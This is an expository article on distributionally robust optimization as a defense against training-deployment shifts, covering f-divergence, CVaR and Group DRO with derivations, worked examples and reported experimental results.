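# Distributionally robust training as a defense against adversarial deployment shifts

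## When deployment differs from the training data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions or fitting statistical models when the probability distribution of future cases is uncertain. It finds the decision with the best average result under the least favorable distribution in a chosen set, whereas ordinary methods optimize the average under one assumed distribution. DRO grew out of operations research, where it was used for problems such as how much stock to order before demand is known. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train models that must keep working when deployment differs from training, including when someone is trying to make the model fail.

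### Training on the average

Most models come from *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). A model with parameters θ incurs a loss ℓ(θ; z) on an example z, and the loss is large when the model does badly. Given n training examples, the trainer picks the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The law of large numbers justifies choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from a distribution P, that average approaches the expected loss under P as the number of examples n grows. Under some regularity conditions it does so for all candidate parameters θ at once, so the model that looks best on the data is close to the best model for P. With few examples, the chosen model can still do worse under P than on the data, because a search over many θ favors those that happen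 to suit the sample. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that other fields found the same problem independently and named it the optimizer's curse, the optimization bias or the error-maximization effect.

More training data reduces overfitting but doesn't correct for a change in the data distribution P. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Shen and Zavlanos (2025) point out that ERM can fail even as the training set grows to infinity, because all the data describes the wrong distribution. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on ERM's excess loss in a new environment, which includes a term proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions. They also construct a case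 in which the loss grows in proportion to that distance, so no general bound can improve on that term.

For example, a deployed model receives ten different requests, all equally likely, and its losses on them are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 1.0. A second model loses 1.2 on every request. ERM selects the first model, which is the right choice as long as the ten requests stay equally likely. If the tenth request starts to arrive twice as often and one of the zero-loss requests stops arriving, the first model's mean loss rises to 1.6, while the second model's stays at 1.2.

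### What changes, and who changes it

Some differences between training and deployment data arise without anyone intending them. For example, hospitals see older patients than they did ten years ago, and a new camera produces slightly different images. This kind of drift can badly hurt a model's performance, but it isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses.

An attacker picks inputs because the model fails on them, so inputs that exploit even a very rare weakness can come to dominate what the deployed model receives. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) starts from the finding that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it.

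Some shifts happen because people adapt to a model without meaning to harm it. Shoppers who learn that a store cuts its prices late in the season wait for the sale, and the store's old demand figures no longer describe their behavior. The deployment distribution then depends on which model (or pricing rule) the developer deploys. Researchers describe this dependence with a *distribution map*. Worst-case analysis suits shifts caused by an attacker well, but may be too pessimistic for drift. When people adapt, it may be the wrong starting point, because deploying the model changes the distribution.

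Which part of the distribution changes also matters. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and the outcome the model must predict or influence stays the same. Shen and Zavlanos built a clear example from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 19,435 patients, the drugs they received and what happened to them over the next two weeks. They randomly deleted half of the training patients who were not fully conscious before treatment, and left the test patients alone. For a policy that assigns treatment at random, the average loss, computed from events such as a second stroke or death, was 0.28 on the training patients and 0.38 on the test patients, more than a third higher. Consciousness is one of the recorded inputs and the deletion within that group was random, so the increase came from the different mix of patients, not from a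 change in how a patient's condition relates to the outcome.

A *Y|X shift* is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose the mix of patients stays the same but the hospital's aftercare gets worse, so a patient of a given age, sex and level of consciousness has a higher risk of a second stroke. The incoming records still look like the training records, so a check on the inputs, which would catch the first kind of shift, will miss this one. Detecting it requires new outcome data. Shen and Zavlanos therefore use two sets of distributions in their method, one for the patients and one for the costs that follow from a given patient and treatment.

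### The worst distribution in a set

DRO replaces the single training distribution with an *ambiguity set* 𝒬 of deployment distributions, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

The inner part, the largest expected loss over the set, is the *robust risk* of θ. (The supremum, sup, is like a maximum, except that the expected loss may approach it without reaching it.) In most modern versions the set is a ball centered on the *nominal distribution*, which is usually the training data with equal weights. The ball's *radius* limits how far a distribution may lie from the center, and different measures of distance give very different defenses.

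Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. If the set contains only one distribution, the problem is ordinary optimization of an average. If it contains every distribution on the possible inputs, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst input, and the problem becomes robust optimization, which guards against each input as if it were certain to occur. Any useful set lies between these two extremes, which give the first model in the ten-request example robust risks of 1.0 and 6.

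The formula also describes a zero-sum game between the learner, who chooses θ, and a fictitious adversary, often called nature, who chooses Q. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) treat it this way in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The learner chooses θ first, and the adversary sees it before choosing Q.

A learner who must choose a model before the adversary chooses a distribution can lose much more than one who chooses second. Suppose the set contains only two distributions. Model A loses 0 under the first and 4 under the second, model B does the reverse, and model C loses 3 under both. A learner who chooses first takes C and loses 3, whereas one who sees the distribution first takes A or B and loses nothing. For sets defined by optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move and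 how far, Shafiee and colleagues give conditions under which this gap disappears and the game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would want to change its choice alone. The robust model is then also the ordinary optimum for one *least favorable* distribution. In an image-classification problem, they computed both the adversary's best reply to the robust model and its equilibrium choice. The best reply produced images that could fool only an algorithm, while the equilibrium choice produced images that could also fool a person.

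The learner-first order is natural for a deployed model because a company releases the model, and attackers then study it for as long as they like.

### The guarantee and its condition

What the learner gets in return for this pessimism is short enough to write on one line. Let P′ be the deployment distribution. Then

$$P'\in\mathcal{Q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{P'}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]\ \le\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

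If the deployment distribution lies in the set, deployed risk is at most the robust risk, because the robust risk is the largest risk over all distributions in the set. This bound holds for any θ, including one trained by ERM. DRO training makes the bound as low as possible.

Suppose the uncertainty set for the two models above contains the training distribution and the one in which the tenth request arrives twice as often. The first model has robust risk 1.6 and the second 1.2, so DRO picks the second. If deployment matches training, the second model's average loss per request is 0.2 higher than the first's. The guarantee is an upper bound on deployed risk, and it leaves open whether the ERM model would have done better. Because it bounds only the average, a model can satisfy it and still fail completely on a particular request.

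Whether the worst-case cost covers the real one depends heavily on the size of the set. In the stroke data, Shen and Zavlanos computed worst-case costs for one family of sets at three sizes and compared them with the random policy's cost of 0.38 on the test patients. The smallest set gave 0.30, which would have left a hospital overconfident. The middle one gave 0.374 and fell just short. The largest gave 0.74, which covered the true figure but was almost twice as high, so it may be of little use to anyone planning a budget.

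A DRO model need not fail badly when the deployment distribution falls just outside the ambiguity set, though. Li and colleagues bound the model's excess loss in a given target environment for one common type of ball. Part of their bound depends on the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, which is zero when the target is inside and grows gradually outside. Another part is a penalty that rises with the radius, so a larger ball covers more targets but increases the penalty. They also recall an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary, unknown shifts is in general impossible from the training sample alone. Practitioners therefore have to assume something about what deployment may look like, and in DRO the ambiguity set is that assumption.

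### Changing the frequencies or changing the requests

What could an adversary do to the model with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6?

Suppose first that the adversary can change only how often each request occurs. It will move probability from the six harmless requests to those with higher losses, especially the tenth. If it can change the frequencies only slightly, the mean loss rises from 1.0 to 1.6, as above. With no limit, it sends the tenth request every time and the mean loss reaches 6. The mean can't go higher, because the adversary can send only requests whose losses the trainer has already measured.

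The adversary may instead change the requests while each keeps its frequency of one in ten. It can reword a harmless request until the model mishandles it, raising the loss from 0 to perhaps 6, or 60. The ten original losses are then no longer enough to determine the worst case, which also depends on how quickly the loss rises as a request moves away from its original form and how far the adversary can move it.

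Sinha and colleagues distinguish the two main families of ambiguity sets in this way. Sets based on *f-divergences*, which measure how strongly one distribution reweights another, work well when the possible examples are fixed in advance. Sets based on the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability must move between examples and how far, also contain distributions over unseen examples. This difference is serious for security because if an attacker disguises a harmful request in wording that never occurred in training, no reweighting of the training requests will produce it, however large the set's radius. The two families overlap somewhat, since turning one request into an exact copy of another in effect changes their frequencies. But a Wasserstein set limits such changes according to the distance between the requests, while an f-divergence set ignores that distance.

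### Origins

Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* considers a seller who must order stock before seeing demand and who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit, and Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to take this approach. If demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the seller orders 115 units, a formula given by Kuhn and colleagues shows that the largest possible expected shortage is 5 units. It occurs when demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. The worst-case distribution depends on the order, so if the seller orders 100 units instead, it becomes 80 or 120 with equal probability. Economists reached the same criterion by studying preferences. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, many people would rather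 bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. With loss in place of utility, this criterion becomes the DRO objective. In DRO, however, someone has to choose the set, which in their theorem comes from the person's own preferences.

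The name came with Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. A real seller has to estimate the mean and variance from data, so their set allows for error in both, and they showed how to size it so that it contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets of this kind can include implausible ones. Scarf's example includes a demand that is always either 90 or 140, which a seller with a year of sales records would not believe. Kuhn and colleagues trace the next step to work published in 2013 and 2016, which defined the set as a neighborhood of the observed data, at first mostly using divergences. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then did the same with transport distances and proved performance guarantees for finite samples. The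 radius of these newer sets can shrink to zero as data accumulates, and according to Li and colleagues, most of the existing theory requires that it does. This is suitable when sampling error is the only concern, but collecting more training data does not remove the threat from a changed population or a determined attacker, so a defense against either needs a radius that stays above zero.

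## Reweighting the training data: f-divergence balls and CVaR

An f-divergence ball leaves the training examples as they are and lets the adversary choose how often each one occurs. Write w(z) = dQ/dP for the factor by which the adversary's distribution Q multiplies the probability of an example z under the nominal distribution P. A weight of 2 makes the example twice as common, and a weight of 0 removes it. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the *f-divergence* of Q from P is

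$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[f(w(Z))\right]$$

If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. The function f determines how much a weight adds to the divergence as it moves away from 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(t) = t log t − t + 1, and the chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². Some authors halve the chi-square, so their radius is half the one given here for the same ball. No finite weight can make a zero probability positive, so the divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under P.

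### From a million weights to two numbers

With radius ρ, the robust risk of a model is

$$\sup_{w\ge 0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\ \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\rho\right\}$$

With a million training examples, the trainer would have to search over a million weights for every candidate θ. Operations researchers found an equivalent problem, called the *dual form*, that has only two unknowns. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) based their training method on the dual form in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

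To derive it, put a price λ ≥ 0 on the divergence limit and a price η, of either sign, on the requirement that the weights average 1. This gives the Lagrangian

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell]+\lambda\left(\rho-\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\right)+\eta\left(1-\mathbb{E}_P[w]\right)=\lambda\rho+\eta+\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(\ell-\eta)-\lambda f(w)\right]$$

For weights that obey both constraints, the added terms are at least zero, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the expected loss. Its maximum over all nonnegative weights, constraints or no constraints, is therefore an upper bound on the robust risk. This maximum is easy to compute, because on the right-hand side each example's weight appears only in that example's own term. The best value of the term is λf\*((ℓ − η)/λ), where f\*(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of st − f(t) is the *convex conjugate* of f. The prices that make the bound as low as possible give

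$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \eta}\left\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\}$$

This upper bound equals the robust risk because the original problem has a linear objective and convex constraints, and because setting every weight to 1 keeps the divergence strictly below its limit whenever ρ > 0. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) uses the same argument, known as Slater's condition, to show that the corresponding bound is exact in a problem about choosing investments. The trainer can therefore minimize over θ, λ and η together, and the whole problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ.

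### KL balls and exponential weights

For the KL divergence the conjugate is f\*(s) = eˢ − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], and substituting this back leaves a single unknown:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\},\qquad w=\frac{e^{\ell/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]}$$

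The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), which is known as *exponential tilting*. A large λ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a small λ concentrates them on the examples with the highest losses. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) either learn λ along with the model's parameters or solve for it by bisection at every training step.

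The first model in the ten-request example has losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6. With a KL radius of 0.1, the expression in braces is 2.53 at λ = 2, 1.91 at λ = 5 and 2.18 at λ = 10. Each value is an upper bound on the robust risk, which is the minimum over λ and occurs very close to λ = 5. At λ = 5, the tenth request weighs e^(6/5) ≈ 3.3 times as much as a harmless one, and its share of the traffic rises from 10% to 25%.

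Exponential weights are a problem if the loss has a heavy tail. As Duchi and Namkoong note, the KL robust risk is finite only if the exponential moments of the loss exist. An estimate from a finite training set is always finite, though, so the developer would see no sign during training if the true robust risk were infinite.

### Chi-square balls and the variance penalty

The chi-square case needs little more than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write μ for the mean loss under P. Since the weights average 1,

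$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell]=\mu+\mathbb{E}_P\left[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)\right]\le\mu+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

The two sides are equal when w = 1 + √(ρ/Var)·(ℓ − μ), so the weights increase linearly with the loss. The robust risk is then the mean loss plus a penalty that grows with the variance of the loss. This formula holds only if none of these weights is negative, a condition that *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) also states.

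The ten losses have variance 3.2, so a radius of 0.2 gives a worst-case loss of 1 + √0.64 = 1.80. The harmless requests get weight 0.75 and the tenth gets 2.25. The formula is exact up to a radius of 3.2, where the harmless requests reach weight zero, and beyond that it overestimates the worst-case loss. At radius 9 the adversary can send the tenth request every time, for a loss of 6, but the formula gives 6.4.

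The earlier example shift, in which the tenth request doubles and one harmless request disappears, has a chi-square divergence of exactly 0.2. It therefore lies on the edge of this ball, and its mean loss of 1.6 is below the ball's worst case of 1.80. Its KL divergence is 0.14, so it falls outside the KL ball of radius 0.1.

For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so a KL radius of 0.1 is roughly comparable to a chi-square radius of 0.2. The matching approximation for KL is the mean plus √(2ρ·variance), which is exact when the loss is normally distributed, as in a worked example in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024). For the ten requests, it also gives 1.80. The true value is higher, at 1.91, because the losses have a long upper tail, and exponential weighting emphasizes that tail more than linear weighting does.

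### CVaR and the worst subpopulation

Instead of charging for every change, a trainer can simply cap the weights. The distributions with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α form the ambiguity set of *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α. In the notation above, f is zero between 0 and 1/α and infinite beyond, its conjugate is max(s, 0)/α, and the best λ is zero. What remains of the dual form is a well-known formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

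$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell-\eta)_+\right]\right\}$$

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The best η is a quantile of the loss called the value-at-risk, as Liang and Yu (2026) recall in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*. Only losses above η count, so improving on cases the model already handles well doesn't lower the objective.

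At α = 0.2, no request can arrive more than five times as often as before. The adversary gives each of the two worst requests half the traffic, so the mean loss is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.0. The formula's minimum over η is also 4.0, reached at any η from 1 to 2. It gives 5 at η = 0 and 4.5 at η = 3.

| Share of traffic | Nominal | KL, radius 0.1 | Chi-square, radius 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
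| Each request with loss 0 | 10% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Each request with loss 1 | 10% | 9.2% | 10% | 0% |
| The request with loss 2 | 10% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 50% |
| The request with loss 6 | 10% | 25.0% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Mean loss | 1.0 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 4.0 |

The second model, with its constant loss of 1.2, beats the first in all three sets.

CVaR has the most natural interpretation of the three. Duchi and Namkoong show that a distribution Q belongs to the set exactly when P is a mixture in which Q has weight at least α. CVaR at level 0.2 is therefore the mean loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the data. If a hospital keeps this number low, the mean loss is low for every such group of patients, including groups that nobody recorded. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, the data come from several populations with different means, and the learner has to pick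 a single point close to all of them. As α falls to zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall average to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any population mean, without using group labels.

The drawback of such broad protection is that the worst fifth of the data may be mislabeled records rather than a meaningful group.

The three sets belong to the Cressie-Read family, which is indexed by a number k. The limit k → 1 gives KL, k = 2 gives chi-square, and k → ∞ corresponds to CVaR. For a given radius, the ball shrinks as k grows because large weights add more to the divergence.

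### Training against the worst weights

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the adversary's move in a Cressie–Read ball as a reweighting chosen once the losses on the sample are known. The usual training loop follows the same order:

1. Compute the current model's loss on each example.
2. Find the worst-case weights, by sorting the losses for CVaR or by a one-dimensional search for KL and chi-square.
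3. Take a gradient step on the weighted average loss, treating the weights as fixed.
4. Repeat with the new model.

Danskin's theorem shows that when the worst-case weights are unique, the gradient in the third step is the true gradient of the robust risk, even though it ignores how the weights depend on θ.

The first step takes the most computation because it goes through the whole training set for every update. Ordinary training avoids this by averaging over a small random batch, and the batch average is correct in expectation. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied computing the worst-case weights inside each batch instead. The resulting estimate is too low on average, because the dual form is minimized over η and λ separately for each batch, and the average of these separate minima can't exceed the minimum for a single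 shared choice.

The ten requests illustrate the bias. If we draw batches of five with replacement, the CVaR of each batch at α = 0.2 is its largest loss. The tenth request is missing from 59% of batches, and the estimate averages 3.23 instead of 4.0. With batches of one, there is nothing to reweight, so the estimate averages 1.0 and the method becomes ERM.

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the CVaR bias is at most of order B/√(αn) for batches of size n. The bound depends on αn, the expected number of worst-case examples in a batch, so protecting a subpopulation of 1% takes batches ten times as large as protecting one of 10%. If the trainer replaces the hard chi-square limit with a penalty on the divergence, the bias falls faster, in proportion to 1/n. From these bounds they obtain algorithms for convex losses that need a number of gradient evaluations independent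 of the size of the training set. For CVaR, getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/(αε²) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, and they show that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case.

In their experiments, the bias was much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, using handwritten digits with some typed ones mixed in, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearly every batch size above 10 had a negligible effect on the final objective. With the penalized chi-square objective on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best value in 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes using the full training set. They also tried an estimator that removes most of the bias by occasionally drawing a very large batch. It has a better theoretical guarantee, but its gradients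 were so noisy that training converged more slowly than with ordinary batches.

As intended, the robust models also reduced the loss in the worst subgroup of digits, by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with almost no harm to average performance. The ImageNet results were more mixed. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%. Levy and colleagues observed that the benefits appear mainly in continuous measures such as the logarithmic loss, and much less in the error rate.

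### How much data robustness takes

When the ball is centered on the training sample, the guarantee from the previous section covers almost no real deployment distribution. Almost any such distribution will produce at least one example that isn't in the sample, so its divergence from the training data is infinite and it lies outside the ball at every radius. A developer wants a guarantee for the ball around the population from which the sample came, and how well the sample's ball approximates that one is a statistical question.

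Duchi and Namkoong answer it for bounded losses and Cressie–Read balls of fixed radius. Let k\* = k/(k − 1). For model classes that are not too complex, the trained model's robust risk exceeds the best achievable one by an amount that shrinks like

$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,k^*)}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where n is now the number of training examples. For k of 2 or more this is the familiar 1/√n of ordinary statistics. At k = 1.5 it is n^(−1/3), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Their matching lower bounds show that no cleverer estimator can avoid this. The proof uses a loss that is almost always zero and very occasionally large. An adversary with cheap access to large weights can make the rare event common, so the robust risk depends heavily on its exact probability, about which a sample of moderate size contains very little information.

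They also tested the method on real data. For a chi-square ball, they trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, replacing 0 to 10% of the handwritten digits with typed ones, and measured the error on typed digits. The robust model here uses their radius of 50 (100 without the factor of one half).

| Typed digits in training | ERM error on typed digits | Robust error on typed digits |
|---|---|---|
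| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

On handwritten digits the robust models lost at most 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy. When the training set had no typed digits, the adversary had none to emphasize, and the overall gain was about half a point. For the typed digit 6 the robust model was worse, with an error of 38.4% against 35.6%. Six typed images per digit tripled the overall gain, and 600 per digit cut the error by more than two-thirds. Reweighting can increase the influence of any trace of the problem in the training sample, but it can't help against an attack that has left no trace there.

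In another of their experiments, a regression that predicts violent crime in 2,118 US communities, the robust models had slightly higher median errors but much lower maximum errors than standard regularized regressions. In the remaining experiment, which classified images of 120 dog breeds, the share of images whose correct breed was among the model's top five predictions rose from 3% to 17% for the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. The overall gain is larger than robustness alone should produce. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that reweighting also acted as a regularizer, so the dog result is weaker evidence for robustness than the other two.

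### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

A classifier's users mostly care about how often it is wrong, which is measured by the *0–1 loss*, equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. For this loss, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the robust risk over any f-divergence ball increases with the ordinary error rate, as long as the robust risk stays below 1. Minimizing the robust risk therefore gives the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, which is already the goal of ERM.

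This is because, with only two possible losses, the adversary does best by raising the weight of all errors by the same factor and lowering the weight of everything else. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on how many errors there are, regardless of where they fall. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of patients, all of them elderly, and another errs on 12%, spread evenly over all ages. With a chi-square radius of 0.2, their worst-case error rates are 23.4% and 26.5%. The first classifier scores better under DRO, although most people worried about a change in the patient population would choose the second.

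In practice nobody trains on the 0–1 loss, because it has no useful gradient. Trainers use a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for this case, and both are weaker than the first:

- If the trainer knows the true distribution and can choose any function at all as the model, then for common substitute losses some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. This also requires f to be differentiable.
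- For finite data and a realistic model with a single numerical output, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a *steeper* loss, one that reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples.

The second of these doesn't make the robust model identical to the ERM model, since a steeper loss usually leads to different parameters. Hu and colleagues argue that the two models differ mostly in their sensitivity to outliers, and their experiments support this. With linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, divergence-based DRO had a higher average test error than ERM on each of eight datasets, from 15.4% against 15.3% on census data to 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. By their first theorem, a model with a higher ordinary error than another also has a worst-case error at least as high.

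They blame the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They instead make all examples in a user-defined group share one weight, an idea Group DRO also uses. On the census data, this reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% under changes in the class proportions, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

The first theorem is consistent with the digit experiment, where reweighting clearly improved accuracy, because the two cover different cases. The theorem compares exact minimizers of the 0–1 error on the worst distribution in the ball. Duchi and Namkoong minimized a logistic loss over a limited class of models and measured the error on one particular minority. A steeper loss can help a great deal there if the hard examples are typed digits and not noise, but nothing in the method distinguishes the two.

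Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) also qualify the result in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. They accept that ERM already solves the robust 0–1 problem on the sample, so a developer can keep the ordinary training objective. But they show that a robust guarantee needs more data, because reweighting can greatly increase small error rates. With a chi-square radius of 0.2, an error rate of 0.1% becomes 1.5%. When a perfect classifier exists, keeping the ordinary error below ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, while keeping the worst-case error below ε at a fixed chi-square radius takes a number proportional to 1/ε².

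Another way around the theorem is to randomize. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the CVaR version of Hu's result. For a deterministic classifier, CVaR at level α of the 0–1 loss is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so a classifier with 90% accuracy has the worst possible CVaR at level 0.1. But five classifiers can each be 90% accurate while at least four of them are right on every example. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps average accuracy at 90%, but no example has an expected loss above 0.2, so CVaR falls from 1 to 0.2. On four benchmark datasets, the paper's method for building such mixtures had better tail performance than deterministic training. The improvement is in expected loss, however, so an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly will soon reach the one classifier in five that fails on it.

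Large neural networks raise a separate difficulty, unrelated to the 0–1 loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) considers models with more parameters than training examples, which can fit every example perfectly. Once all the losses are zero, their weighted average is zero whatever the weights are. Many different models fit the data perfectly, but for linear models with squared loss and linearly independent training inputs, the weights don't affect which one training arrives at. Every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, so only one perfect fit is reachable from a given starting point.

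They prove a similar result for very wide networks, if the weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small, and they extend the analysis to classification. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. The other remedy is to stop training early, before the losses that the adversary would reweight have disappeared.

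## Group weights and the record on natural shifts

An adversary that reweights individual examples can put extra weight on any of them, including the mislabeled ones. *Group DRO* gives it far less freedom. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the adversary chooses only how much of the traffic comes from each group. The mix of examples within a group stays the same. If the groups have distributions P₁, …, Pₘ, then

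$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\},\qquad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\max_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]$$

The robust risk is the mean loss of the worst group, because no weighted average of the group losses can exceed the largest one.

The robust risk now depends on how the developer draws the groups. For the ten requests with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, putting the first five in one group and the last five in another gives group means of 0 and 2.0, so the robust risk is 2.0. If the groups are instead the odd-numbered and even-numbered requests, the means are 0.6 and 1.4, and the adversary can raise the risk only to 1.4.

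Groups also avoid the limitation shown by Hu and colleagues' theorem, that an f-divergence adversary ignores where a classifier's errors fall. In the earlier example, one classifier errs on 10% of patients, all elderly, and another errs on 12%, spread evenly over all ages. If a fifth of the patients are elderly and age defines the groups, the classifiers' worst-group error rates are 50% and 12%, so Group DRO picks the second.

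### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large neural networks this way. In each step, the adversary multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}}$$

The model then takes a gradient step on the losses weighted by the new q. With step size η = 0.1, equal starting weights and group losses of 0 and 2.0, the second group's weight rises to 55% after one step and would reach 88% after ten if the model didn't improve. These weights accumulate over training, whereas KL weights depend only on the current losses. Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable. Their own algorithm took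 about as long as ordinary training, and they proved that for convex losses its error shrinks like 1/√T over T steps.

They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the right answer. For *Waterbirds*, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether hair is blond or dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In *MultiNLI*, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often, but not always, appear in contradictions.

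A chi-square ball needs a radius of about 85 to contain a deployment with only waterbirds on land. A ball that large also contains every distribution spread evenly over any 56 images, such as 56 mislabeled ones. Group DRO covers the waterbirds-on-land shift without covering those other distributions.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
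|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard training | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard training | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
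| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

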